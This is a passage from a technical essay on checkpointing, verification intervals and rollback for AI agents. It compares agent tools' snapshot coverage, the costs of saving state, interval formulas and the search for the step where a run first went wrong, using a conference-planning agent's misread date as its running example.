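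| Cursor | Before significant changes | Stays as it was | Not specified | Subagent edits only partly restored in spring 2026 |
| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | Before an approved file edit | Goes back with the files | Project files return to the snapshot | Project files return to the snapshot |
| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | At each user interaction | User chooses whether to rewind it | Not undone | Manual edits not undone |
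| Hermes Agent | Before file edits and certain shell commands, at most once per turn | Loses the latest turn | Saved in part, probably skipped by default | User's edits kept by default |
| LangGraph | After each round of nodes | Goes back, as part of the graph's state | Not covered | Not covered |

Shell commands are the most important gap because agents use them constantly. If Claude Code changes a setting with its file editor, the user can undo the change with `/rewind`, but Anthropic says the user can't undo the same change made with a shell command. Anthropic describes a small exception in its toolkit for building agents on Claude Code, where a restore can undo a shell command's change to a file if an editing tool had also modified that file in the main conversation.

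Hermes Agent does more to cover shell commands. It takes a snapshot before running any command on a list of destructive ones, including `rm`, `mv` and `sed -i`, but the list doesn't cover a Python script that overwrites a file. By default, Hermes Agent restores only files whose contents still match what its editing tools last wrote. This protects the user's edits, but a file changed by `sed -i` wouldn't match either, so Hermes Agent would probably treat the agent's change as the user's and not restore the file. The `--all` option restores everything, including files that the user has edited since.

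Checkpoints can also miss edits made by subagents, the helper agents to which a main agent delegates work. In a spring 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user reported that restoring a checkpoint reverted only the main agent's changes. Support called this a known issue and recommended using Git to undo the rest. Anthropic also recommends Git for undoing the edits of most subagents in Claude Code.

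Documentation can also be unreliable. GitHub says that its Copilot CLI restores only the files that Copilot changed and skips any the user has edited since, but warns on the same page that rewinding reverts the whole workspace, including manual edits and the results of shell commands. Users can find out which is true by testing it on a project they don't mind losing.

When a tool saves a checkpoint matters as much as what the checkpoint covers. Claude Code saves one before each user prompt. If the committee sends one brief and the agent works through 45 steps without another prompt, the only checkpoint is from before step 1. Hermes Agent would do little better, since it takes at most one snapshot of a directory per turn. Gemini CLI saves before each approved file edit, so it could have a snapshot from just before a file-tool edit at step 12. But checkpointing is off by default in both Gemini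 CLI and Hermes Agent. Hermes Agent also takes no checkpoints when its commands run in a container, even if the user chose the container for safety.

### What saving and restoring costs

Dong and colleagues measured the overhead of full checkpoints, which save both files and running programs, on a workload that uses them heavily. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B searched through many possible sequences of actions to try to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real problems in Python projects. Each search saved about 26 checkpoints and restored about 28. The researchers recorded these operations and repeated them on six systems, all on their own hardware.

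| Method | Average save | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| File copy, then repeat all actions | 313 ms (one copy per run) | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker virtual-machine snapshots | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox, virtual-machine snapshots | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, virtual-machine snapshots | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox is fast because each step changes, on average, only about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the program's memory. It also saves while the agent waits for the model, so the agent loses no time. Full runs with DeltaBox took 1% to 2% longer than the model and its actions alone. With E2B they took 64% to 86% longer, and with CubeSandbox 74% to 104% longer. Most of E2B's overhead came from saving.

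These figures come from the system's designers and matter most for a workload that restores constantly. An agent that discovers one error late restores once, so the difference between 2 milliseconds and half a second would be negligible. Save time matters more, because the harness has to save before it knows which step will go wrong. At E2B's average, saving after each of the conference agent's 45 steps would take about 48 seconds, which is tolerable for planning a conference but expensive for an organisation running thousands of agents.

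Speed also requires more memory. Each frozen duplicate in DeltaBox holds on to memory that has changed since, and without a limit the total grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can discard duplicates and restore from the copies on disk, which raises the restore time to about 9 milliseconds. It can also skip saving after actions that only read files, which accounted for 77% of the checkpoints in a typical run, but restoring to one of those points then means repeating the reads. A third option is to delete checkpoints that the search can no longer reach, but this is poorly suited to errors found late, because nobody knows in advance which old checkpoint will be needed.

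Other systems make different trade-offs. Dong and colleagues describe Crab, which monitors the operating system to decide how much each checkpoint needs to save, as complementary to their own work. BranchFS gives an agent separate branches of its files but does not cover running programs. Guo and colleagues report that state management, including remote recovery, added 1% to 3% to completion time on system and database administration tasks.

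### Keeping checkpoints out of the agent's reach

An agent with a semantic error keeps working and keeps all its permissions, so it may damage its own checkpoints, which a machine that stops when it fails cannot do. If the agent can delete or overwrite its checkpoints, they are exposed to the same mistakes as its other files.

A hidden Git repository protects snapshots against mishaps in the project's own history, such as a careless `git reset`. It gives little protection against an agent with a general-purpose shell. Gemini CLI and Hermes Agent both keep their snapshots in folders under the user's home directory, where a program running with the user's permissions can normally delete anything. An agent asked to free up disk space could erase them with one ordinary-looking command. (A later section covers agents that deleted backups.)

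DeltaBox is more isolated, but perhaps not completely. Its index of checkpoints is on the host machine, but the saved file layers and program images are inside the virtual machine where the agent works. An agent with administrator rights there could presumably damage them. It would be safer for the host to take a snapshot of the whole virtual machine and store it outside that machine, but this has the higher overhead shown in the table.

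Giving an agent access to the restore command is also a risk. On Sprites, a sandbox service, an agent can create a checkpoint before trying something risky and restore it if the attempt fails. This is useful when a software installation fails, because the agent can see that something broke. But an agent that has misdiagnosed its problem could use the same command to discard hours of sound work. One reasonable arrangement is to let the agent create checkpoints freely while the harness or a person controls restoring and deleting them. Hermes Agent saves the current state before each rollback, so the user can reverse a mistaken restore.

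### The spreadsheet at step 45

The location of the committee's spreadsheet and the way the agent changed it determine whether any checkpoint holds the version from before step 12. If the spreadsheet is an online document, only the online service's version history has the earlier contents. If it is in the agent's working folder, the agent probably changed it by running a Python script, since the text-editing tools that coding agents use don't handle spreadsheet formats well. Claude Code would not track that change, and Gemini CLI would have the old version only if it had saved a snapshot before an earlier file edit.

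Suppose a good copy exists, and a committee member has added the caterer's name since step 12:

| Cell | Before step 12 | After the agent's edit | At step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference date | Empty | 3 April | 3 April |
| Caterer | Empty | Empty | Marlow Catering |

Suppose an agent writes the wrong date in a file and someone later adds a caterer. Restoring the whole file to its state before the agent's edit removes both changes. A tool that skips any file edited since the agent last wrote to it leaves both in place.

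Comparing all three versions cell by cell gives a better result. The date changed between the first and second versions and then stayed the same, so the agent entered it and nobody has edited it since. The caterer changed only between the second and third, so the committee entered it. The harness can therefore correct the date and keep the caterer. If a committee member had changed the date cell to "3 April, evening", that cell would also differ between the second and third versions, and a person would have to decide what to keep.

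This comparison needs saved copies from before and after the agent's edit, and software that can read individual cells. Git's ordinary text comparison can't read the cells of an Excel file because it treats the file as a single block of data. The correct date has to come from somewhere else, because the checkpoint holds only an empty cell.

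## How often to checkpoint and how much history to keep

Each checkpoint takes time to save and space to store, and each check of an agent's work takes a model's or a person's time. A harness therefore needs a policy on how often to save, how often to check and how many old checkpoints to keep. Engineers worked out decades ago how often a large computer should save its state in case it crashes. Their rule doesn't directly apply to an agent that misreads a date and keeps working without crashing.

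### The rule for crashes

A computer that saves often spends much of its time saving, and one that saves rarely loses a lot of work when it crashes. J. W. Young published a formula for the best compromise in 1974, and Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation of it. Suppose that crashes come every F hours on average, a save takes S hours, and the computer saves every T hours. Between two crashes it saves F/T times, at a cost of F·S/T hours. On average a crash strikes halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 hours of work. Restoring the checkpoint takes a fixed time R. The time lost per crash is

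F·S/T + T/2 + R

and it is smallest when T = √(2·F·S). With a crash every hour and a one-second save, the best interval is about 1.4 minutes. With a 30-second save it is 7.7 minutes. J. T. Daly later refined the formula to allow for recovery time, and engineers now call it the Young–Daly rule.

People who train language models still use the rule. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 GPUs that failed every 56 hours on average and took 18 to 32 seconds to save each checkpoint. In the earlier phases, the engineers saved about a third as often as the rule recommends and lost 2% to 3% of the time to failures. They later shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes, which was still 1.4 times the recommended value. The total time lost was then 1.82%, against a theoretical minimum of 1.72%, so a roughly right interval is good enough.

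Some agent failures produce an error message, and a recent checkpoint works well for those. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the energy used per completed goal across eight ways to recover from tool failures. On the main model, going back one turn and repeating it used the least energy, whether the failure came early or late. After late failures, it used 20.2% less than restarting the task.

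The Young–Daly rule assumes that crashes are detected immediately, so the only work lost is what was done since the newest checkpoint. After a silent error, the newest checkpoint may be unusable, in which case more work is lost. The rule also requires the average time between errors, which is easy to measure for crashes but hard to estimate for silent errors.

### Errors that surface after a delay

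Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, extended the theory to silent errors, such as a flipped bit that corrupts a calculation without stopping it. In one of their two models, each error is discovered after a random delay. They proved that slower detection doesn't call for longer intervals between saves, contrary to the conclusion of an earlier paper by Lu, Zheng and Chien. A rollback discards the good work done between the last good checkpoint and the error, which is half an interval on average. It also discards everything done between the error and its discovery, but that loss is the same however often the computer saves. The best interval is therefore still about √(2·F·S), where F is now the average time between errors.

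Saxena and colleagues reach a different answer. With an error every hour, a one-second save and a two-minute delay, their best interval rises from 1.4 minutes to just over two. But their formula rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so a delay shorter than one interval adds nothing to the time lost. An error that enters late in an interval often surfaces after the next save. Averaged over all the times an error can enter, the delay adds its full length to the time lost, as in Aupy and colleagues' model. The two papers agree that a system needs more than one checkpoint, because even with quick detection, an error can surface during a save and corrupt the newest copy.

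Aupy and colleagues' result holds if the system keeps every checkpoint and somebody can tell which ones predate the error. They also calculated the risk that all the saved checkpoints are corrupted when the system keeps only the newest few. In their example, errors occur about every nine hours and surface after 18 minutes on average, a save takes ten minutes, and the computer keeps three checkpoints during a ten-day job. The best interval between checkpoints is about 100 minutes, and the chance of finding all three corrupted at some point in the job is 1 in 2,617. If saves become ten times faster, the best interval falls below 35 minutes and the chance rises to one in two, because three checkpoints then cover a much shorter period while errors take just as long to surface.

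An agent's harness can also end up with a shorter history when it saves more often. If it keeps the ten newest checkpoints and saves at each user prompt, they may cover a week of work, but if its developers switch to saving at every step, they cover only the last ten steps.

### Errors that only a check can find

Aupy and colleagues' other model assumes that an error stays hidden until the system runs an explicit check. They consider this more realistic, because it is unclear how anyone would know when the error occurred without a check. The system always runs a check just before saving certain checkpoints, so those are known to be good, and it never has to roll back past the latest of them.

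The system should run several checks between saves if checks are faster, and save several times between checks if saves are faster. In the second case, when a check fails, the system restores the newest unchecked checkpoint, checks it, and moves to an older one if it is bad. With a 100-second check and a 6-second save, the best pattern is three saves per check. With a 300-second check and a 60-second save, it is two. Aupy and colleagues conclude that extra saves help only when a save takes much less time than a check.

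Saving an agent's state usually takes less time and effort than checking its work. Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox saves an agent's files and running programs in about 11 milliseconds, whereas a check takes a call to a model or some of a person's attention.

### How many steps to take between checks

The same reasoning gives a rule for agents. Suppose each step has a chance e of introducing an error, errors never correct themselves, and after every k steps the harness runs a check that takes as much work as c steps and is always correct. If the check finds an error, the harness returns to the last accepted checkpoint and the agent repeats all k steps.

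One attempt at a stretch of k steps costs k + c. It succeeds only if every step is right, which has probability (1 − e)^k, so the agent needs (1 − e)^(−k) attempts on average. Dividing the total by the k useful steps gives the cost per useful step:

(1 + c/k) · (1 − e)^(−k)

The factor on the left falls as checks become rarer, and the factor on the right rises because each failure wastes more work. For small e and c, the product is smallest near k = √(c/e). If 1% of steps have an error and a check takes as much work as four steps, then k = 20.

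| Steps between checks | Average attempts per stretch | Cost per useful step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 5.05 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.55 |
| 18 | 1.20 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| 40 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 2.84 |

Any interval from 10 to 30 steps keeps overhead within 6% of the minimum. Checking every step adds far more overhead than checking too rarely by a similar factor.

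Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove a theorem with the same cost formula and solve it exactly. Writing β for −ln(1 − e), the best interval is

k = ½ · (√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

For e = 0.01 and c = 4, this gives a k of about 18, slightly less than the approximation. The 2 in Young's formula disappears because a crash destroys half an interval of work on average, while an error found by a check at the end of a stretch makes the agent repeat all k steps.

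The researchers tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each of which depended on the one before. The model made an error in about 4.9% of steps. They counted a check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, and in each case the formula correctly predicted which of the tested intervals would require the least work: 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively. On 100 new chains, checking every four steps and rolling back left one wrong answer. In a separate test without checks, 51 of 100 chains came out right. The test favoured the theory because a program could calculate the correct result of any stretch and compare it with the model's, which no program can do for a task like planning a conference.

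The formula also assumes that a check takes the same effort however much work it covers. That is reasonable for comparing a finished spreadsheet with the brief, but a reviewer who reads the whole log has more to read with every step. Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that if the effort is purely proportional to the number of steps, the best interval is one step, because waiting saves nothing. If a check takes a fixed effort equal to four steps, plus a fifth of a step for each step reviewed, the best interval is about 17 steps, so a small amount of reading per step hardly changes the best interval.

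The formula counts only steps, and this is a serious limitation for agents that act on the outside world. Checking after 18 steps instead of 20 changes the cost by about 0.2%. For the conference agent, it also decides whether the check comes before or after the hotel booking at step 20. (A later section covers how long to hold such actions back.)

### How far back the checkpoints should reach

With perfect checks, a harness needs only the checkpoint from the last check that passed. Most agents have nothing like a perfect check, and their errors are found when something happens to contradict them, as the venue's reply did at step 45. The harness then needs a checkpoint from before the error.

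Suppose an undiscovered error has the same chance of surfacing at every step, so detection latency follows an exponential distribution, and the mean latency is 10 steps. The probability that an error stays hidden for more than h steps is then exp(−h/10), which falls below 1% when h exceeds 10 · ln 100, or about 46 steps. If the harness saves a checkpoint every 20 steps, it must keep four to be sure of covering 46 steps, because the newest may have just been saved. The conference error could be rolled back, since the checkpoint from step 7 is 38 steps old at step 45.

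The required history grows in proportion to the mean delay. Wang and colleagues found an average of 18 steps between an error and its visible symptoms, which would require about 83 steps of history. But the longest delay in their 88 runs was 126 steps. If delays were exponentially distributed with a mean of 18, the chance of one at least that long in 88 runs would be only about 8%. This is weak evidence that long delays are more common than an exponential distribution predicts.

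Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the longer an error has stayed hidden, the less likely it is to surface at the next step. This is plausible for agents, because a wrong value that causes an error message surfaces quickly, while one that is consistent with everything the agent sees can last until an outsider objects. The table compares an exponential distribution with a heavy-tailed one, both with a mean of 10 steps. In the heavy-tailed one, an error stays hidden for more than h steps with probability (1 + h/10)^(−2).

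| Acceptable share of errors older than the oldest checkpoint | History needed, exponential | History needed, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 steps | 22 steps |
| 1% | 46 steps | 90 steps |
| 0.1% | 69 steps | 306 steps |

The two distributions are almost the same at the 10% level, so a developer couldn't tell from a few dozen typical errors which one applies. The difference appears only among rare errors that stay hidden for a long time, which also have the most time to spread.

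Keeping every checkpoint is simplest for a run of 45 steps, especially if the snapshots share unchanged data. For longer runs, a harness can thin out old checkpoints. If it keeps copies that are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps old, eight checkpoints cover 128 steps. Older copies are further apart, so a rollback may discard some good work from before the error, but no more than about as many steps as the error went undetected. Aupy and colleagues suggest future research on keeping some older checkpoints in place of the newest ones. Keeping the checkpoint from the start of the run also makes sense, as does keeping checkpoints after the run ends, because a wrong note in persistent memory may not surface until a later session.

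### Saving at every step and checking rarely

Because saving takes few resources, an agent's harness can save after every step and check for errors only every 20 or so. If a check fails and someone can find the first wrong step, the agent restarts from just before it and keeps the earlier good steps.

Suppose that finding that step takes no work. Each round of k steps and a check then yields (1 − e)(1 − (1 − e)^k)/e good steps on average. With e = 0.01 and c = 4, the average work per useful step falls from 1.46 to 1.32, and the best interval rises to about 27 steps. This is close to √(2c/e). The 2 from Young's formula returns because an error now wastes only about half an interval on average, as a crash does.

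Finding the first wrong step takes work. If it takes d steps per error, it adds about 0.01·d to the work per useful step, so locating errors saves work only if d is below about 14. Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search, which checks the middle checkpoint and halves the remaining range each time. For 27 steps that takes about five checks, or 20 steps of work, which is more than the search saves. When the steps only write drafts, repeating the whole stretch may take less work. Locating the error is more valuable when the stretch contains actions that the agent should not repeat, such as payments.

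### Checks that miss errors

A real check sometimes accepts wrong work and sometimes rejects good work. Zhao, Guo and colleagues work out what happens when the harness checks each step t times and keeps the step only if every check accepts it. If one check accepts a wrong step with probability a and a right step with probability b, the odds that an accepted step is wrong are

(e / (1 − e)) · (a/b)^t

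Repeating a check therefore helps only if it accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. How much it helps depends on a/b, the rate at which it accepts wrong steps divided by the rate at which it accepts right ones. The monitor that Zhao, Li and colleagues tested on coding agents caught 28.8% of the runs that could no longer be recovered and falsely flagged 2% to 3% of good ones. A check with the same rates on single steps would have a ratio of about 0.73, so running it once would cut the odds of an error by only about a quarter.

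Even that assumes that repeated checks make independent mistakes. In Zhao, Guo and colleagues' tests, whether GPT-6 Astra accepted an answer depended on the particular answer, so repeating the check could repeat the mistake. For example, if a second model misreads "03/04" as 3 April, it will approve that date however many times the harness repeats the check.

Quick, imperfect checks are still useful alongside slow, accurate ones. In one of the paper's calculations, 5% of steps are wrong. A quick check takes a fifth as much work as a step, misses 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. A perfect check takes as much work as two steps. Running only perfect checks, one every five steps, takes 1.81 steps' worth of work per useful step. Running two quick checks on each step lowers this to 1.63 but leaves a small risk of failure. Running one quick check per step and a perfect check every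 51 steps lowers it to 1.41 and leaves no errors.

A harness must also keep more history if its checks can miss errors. If each check catches an existing error 80% of the time and misses are independent, the error gets past one check with probability 0.2 and past three with probability 0.008. Keeping the checkpoints from the last three checks therefore covers more than 99% of errors.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, study which check to run when one of the available checks may have stopped working. In their model, agents pass work along a chain, each agent may add an error, and a check may catch errors inherited from earlier agents. If each agent adds an error 10% of the time and nobody checks, 93% of the work is corrupted after 25 agents. With a check that catches 60% of inherited errors, the share levels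 off at about 16%, however long the chain.

The harness can choose a cheap automated test, a more expensive independent reviewer, a still more expensive method that redoes the work several times, or no check at all. The cheap test sometimes degrades without notice, and the harness sees only a noisy signal of whether this has happened. In one example, the cheap test is the best choice until the estimated probability of degradation passes about 35%, after which repeating the work is best. Choosing checks based on this estimate gave an error rate of 13.7%, against 18.3% for the best fixed mixture of checks at the same cost. It gained nothing if the signal was uninformative or if the same check was best whether or not the test had degraded. These results come from simulations with invented prices and error rates. They show that knowing whether a check still works has value, but not how much it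 has for real agents.

The conference agent has a similar choice. It can quickly compare the hotel confirmation with its own spreadsheet, which can't reveal that the date is wrong, or take longer and ask the venue, which can.

### Error rates that change during a run

The formula for k assumes that every step is equally risky. Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that the formula can still give bounds when the risk varies. If the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors, stays between a low and a high value, the expected work per useful step lies between the formula's results for those two values. For example, with a check every 20 steps that takes as much work as four steps, an error rate that varies between 0.5% and 3% gives an expected 1.33 to 2.21 steps of work per useful step.

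Researchers haven't settled whether agents become more or less reliable as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts that Ord first proposed a constant failure rate and later concluded that the rate falls during a task. The paper argues that comparing success on short and long tasks can't answer the question. If each task has its own constant failure rate, runs on the hardest tasks fail first, leaving mostly runs on easier tasks, so the average rate appears to fall even though no task's rate has. Repeated runs of the same task avoid this problem.

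*Beyond pass@1* (2026), by contrast, reports that reliability fell faster with task length than independent errors would explain, and attributes this to errors that occur together. This explanation is doubtful because, at the same average error rate, clustering errors in a few runs leaves more runs with no errors. An error rate that rises during long tasks would fit the finding better.

Errors cluster in models' reasoning traces, where *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. This doesn't change the best interval between checks, because one error is enough to make the agent repeat the whole stretch. It does matter if a rollback leaves traces of the failure behind, because the agent then starts its next attempt at the higher error rate.

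A harness that knows where errors are likely should check more often there. The best interval is proportional to 1/√e, where e is the error rate, so the interval should halve when the error rate quadruples.

### Retries that repeat the same mistake

The formula also assumes that each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt, but an agent that misread an ambiguous brief may misread it again. Suppose the first attempt at a 20-step stretch fails 18% of the time, as before, but a retry fails 90% of the time. The average number of attempts rises from 1.22 to 2.82, and the cost per useful step rises from 1.47 to 3.39. The best interval falls to about seven steps, because failures now lead to so many retries that it is better to catch them on short stretches. No interval helps if retries always fail.

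One reason a retry can do worse than the first attempt is that the failed attempt stays in the agent's context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this as a higher error rate on later attempts. For a 20-step task with an error rate of 1% per step on the first attempt and 5% on later ones, the paper's formula gives a 92.5% chance of success within three attempts. If the harness clears each failed attempt from the context, so that the rate stays at 1%, the chance is 99.4%.

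Clearing the context removes the bad example, but it also removes the agent's only evidence that its first reading was wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent requests a rollback, giving a concrete reason, and the harness returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. Telling the conference agent that the date is 4 March would prevent it from repeating the mistake, but telling it only that the booking was wrong might not.

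### When to ask a person to check

A check that asks the user a question takes up the user's time. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking hotels and filling a shopping cart. Most of them disliked being able to check only at the end. When a result looked wrong, they usually read the log from the beginning, found the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

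The researchers modelled this sequence with a time for each part and a chance of success for each step. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and picks the confirmation points that minimise the expected total time. For a 16-step image-editing task, it places a confirmation at nearly every step when the agent gets 70% of steps right, and only one, at the end, when the agent gets 99% right. This agrees with the earlier rule for agents that restart from the first wrong step. Confirming takes about as long as one agent step in this task, so c = 1, and at a 1% error rate √(2c/e) is about 14 steps.

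They then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents with planted errors on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Confirming at the scheduled points took 229 seconds per task on average, against 265 seconds when people confirmed only at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled confirmations. The benefit depended on where the error was:

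- Errors early in the task: total time fell by about 29%.
- Errors in the middle: it fell by about 2%.
- Errors late in the task: it rose by 4.5%, because the extra confirmations had found nothing to save.

People also confirmed faster when they had less to review, taking 38% less time per confirmation.

The agents in the test got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. A more reliable agent would need fewer interruptions, and they would save the user less time. The study measured time and did not count harm such as a wrong payment. The model also assumes that people will recognise wrong work when they look at it, but in the initial study participants missed an existing error in five of 40 task attempts, sometimes because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

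If the agent asked after step 8 whether the conference was on 3 April, any committee member could correct the date in a few seconds without reading a log. The algorithm would choose that moment only if somebody had specified that interpreting a date is riskier than the steps around it.

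## Finding the last good step and what can be kept

The venue's reply at step 45 shows that 3 April is wrong but not where the mistake began, which someone has to find before rolling back. They can then either discard everything done since that point or keep the work that the error didn't affect.

### Asking a model where a run went wrong

The obvious approach is to give a language model the log of the failed run and ask which step caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* on Who&When, their collection of 184 failed runs. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total marking the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest mistaken action whose correction alone would have made the run succeed.

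GPT-4o did best when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, naming the exact step in 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would have scored about 11.6%, because many runs had ten steps or fewer. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were also far from usable.

Newer models do better on the same runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing methods, including those from the 2025 study, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and they found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the Who&When runs. Those runs average 22 steps. The paper's own collection, LongRCA, has 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, and the error behind the failure entered a median of 48 steps before the end. The best of the five methods scored 13.2% on these runs. The tasks differ too, so length may not explain the whole drop.

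In one LongRCA run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected the food and activity budget but not the hotel cost, so anyone who started from that correction would have looked in the wrong place. To avoid such mistakes, LongRCA's own method, which scored 24.1%, picks out suspicious steps, rereads their original text and looks up any earlier instruction behind them to see whether the agent made the error or inherited it.

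*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges on TRAVERSE, a set of 1,423 runs with human labels. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B.

| Failed runs | Best result | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | GPT-4o, reading step by step | 14.2% |
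| LongRCA, all runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, best existing method | 13.2% |
| LongRCA, all runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, new method | 24.1% |
| LongRCA, 200-run sample | GPT-5.6 Sol, new method | 30.0% |
| LongRCA, 200-run sample | Kimi K3, new method | 31.5% |
| TRAVERSE, software engineering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% |
| TRAVERSE, command-line tasks | GPT-5.5 | 32.3% |
| TRAVERSE, biology data analysis (about 10 steps) | GPT-5.5 | 63.2% |

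Finding the right step is hard partly because people disagree about which one it is. Two annotators labelling the same LongRCA run chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of paired labels were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled these disagreements before scoring, but a model that misses the official step may still have chosen a defensible one.

The last good step also depends on how a mistake is defined. Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. Under that rule, reading "03/04" as 3 April might not count if nothing had yet shown the agent that the committee writes the month first. Under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition, step 8 would be the mistake regardless. This second definition is more useful for rollback, because a reasonable guess that turns out to be wrong still has to be removed.

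In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually with no single turning point. When a run does have a turning point, the most visible mistakes are a poor guide to where it is. A model classified only 39% of the mistakes in the last third of a run as new, and the rest as consequences of earlier ones.

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. They also used it to choose the best of several complete attempts, which raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%. They have not tested whether restoring an agent to the step Scout identifies would help as much.

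### Searching checkpoints by halving

If the harness has saved a checkpoint after every step, and someone can tell a sound checkpoint from a corrupted one, the binary search that Aupy and colleagues suggest will find the onset. Each check of the middle remaining checkpoint shows which half contains the onset. Git's `bisect` command uses the same method to find the change that broke a program. A run of 45 steps needs six checks, and one of 156 needs eight.

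For the conference, the test could be whether anything in the checkpoint gives the date as 3 April:

| Check | Checkpoint after step | Where 3 April appears | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | Context, memory, spreadsheet | Bad |
| 2 | 11 | Context, memory | Bad |
| 3 | 5 | Nowhere | Good |
| 4 | 8 | Context | Bad |
| 5 | 6 | Nowhere | Good |
| 6 | 7 | Nowhere | Good |

The error entered at step 8, so the harness should restore the checkpoint from step 7. The test has to cover every layer of state. If it checked only memory and files, the search would identify step 10 as the source of the error, and the harness would restore the checkpoint from step 9, whose context already contains the misreading.

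The agent could not have run this search before step 45, because it had no correct date to compare with. When nobody knows what a corrupted checkpoint looks like, the remaining test is to replay the run from each checkpoint and see whether it fails. That is slow, and replaying real actions could book the hotel again.

Replays are also misleading when a fault is intermittent. An agent replayed from the sound checkpoint at step 7 would read the ambiguous brief again. If it misread the brief half the time, a test based on one replay would wrongly reject that checkpoint half the time and send the search too far back. Requiring five failures in a row would reduce the chance of wrongly rejecting it to about 3%, but five replays at each of six checkpoints could take far more work than starting again.

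A model's judgement is a weak substitute for a real test. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o read a log, choose the half that contained the mistake, and repeat the process on that half. A wrong choice at any stage excludes the true step from the rest of the search. On their longer runs, this method used about 35,000 tokens per run and found the exact step 6.9% of the time, while reading step by step used about 88,000 tokens and scored 7.9%. On LongRCA, halving scored 3.4%, roughly what eight independent decisions would give if each were right 65% of the time.

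### Going back too far or not far enough

A rollback doesn't require knowing the exact step where the error began, because any checkpoint from before that step is free of it. If the harness returns the conference agent to step 5, the agent repeats two sound steps. If it returns the agent to step 9, the misreading remains, and the agent may build the same plan around 3 April until something contradicts that date again.

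It is therefore usually better to restore to a point earlier than the suspected error. On TRAVERSE's software runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact error step in 21.9% of cases and came within three steps in 48.7%. Counting back three steps from its guess and restoring to the state just before that step would have given a sound checkpoint in those 48.7% of runs, and in any others where the guess was too early.

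As a rough rule, if a restore that leaves the error in place wastes L steps, going back one step further is worthwhile when the chance that the error entered at that step is more than 1/L. For example, if a failed restore wastes 40 steps, the harness should go back past any step with more than a 2.5% chance of being where the error entered.

The rule assumes that repeating a step costs no more than the work in it. That is true of reading an abstract but not of paying a deposit. (A later section covers actions that an agent repeats after a restore.)

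### Repairing only what the error touched

The simplest rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint. Zhuang and colleagues' AgentRewind does this but keeps a summary of the failed attempt. Selective repair would keep sound work such as the speaker list, but it needs a record of what each piece of work depended on.

*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a database algorithm called Delete and Rederive, which first deletes every entry that a change might affect, then restores those that the remaining data still support. The first pass can safely delete too much because the second restores whatever was sound.

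In 2010, Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, applied a related idea to a whole Linux computer after a break-in. Their system, Retro, works as follows:

1. During normal use, it logs what each program reads and writes, and takes periodic snapshots of the files.
2. After a break-in, an administrator identifies the action that let the attacker in.
3. Retro restores the files that this action changed and replaces the action with one that does nothing.
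4. It goes through later actions in order. It repeats legitimate writes to the restored files. If an action read one of those files, Retro repeats it only if it would now read something different.
5. If a repeated action changes other files, Retro treats the actions that used those files in the same way.

Suppose an attacker adds an account to the password file, an administrator then adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. Retro restores the file from before the attack and repeats the administrator's command. Alice's login also read the file, but it used only her entry, which is unchanged, so Retro ends the repair without repeating the login.

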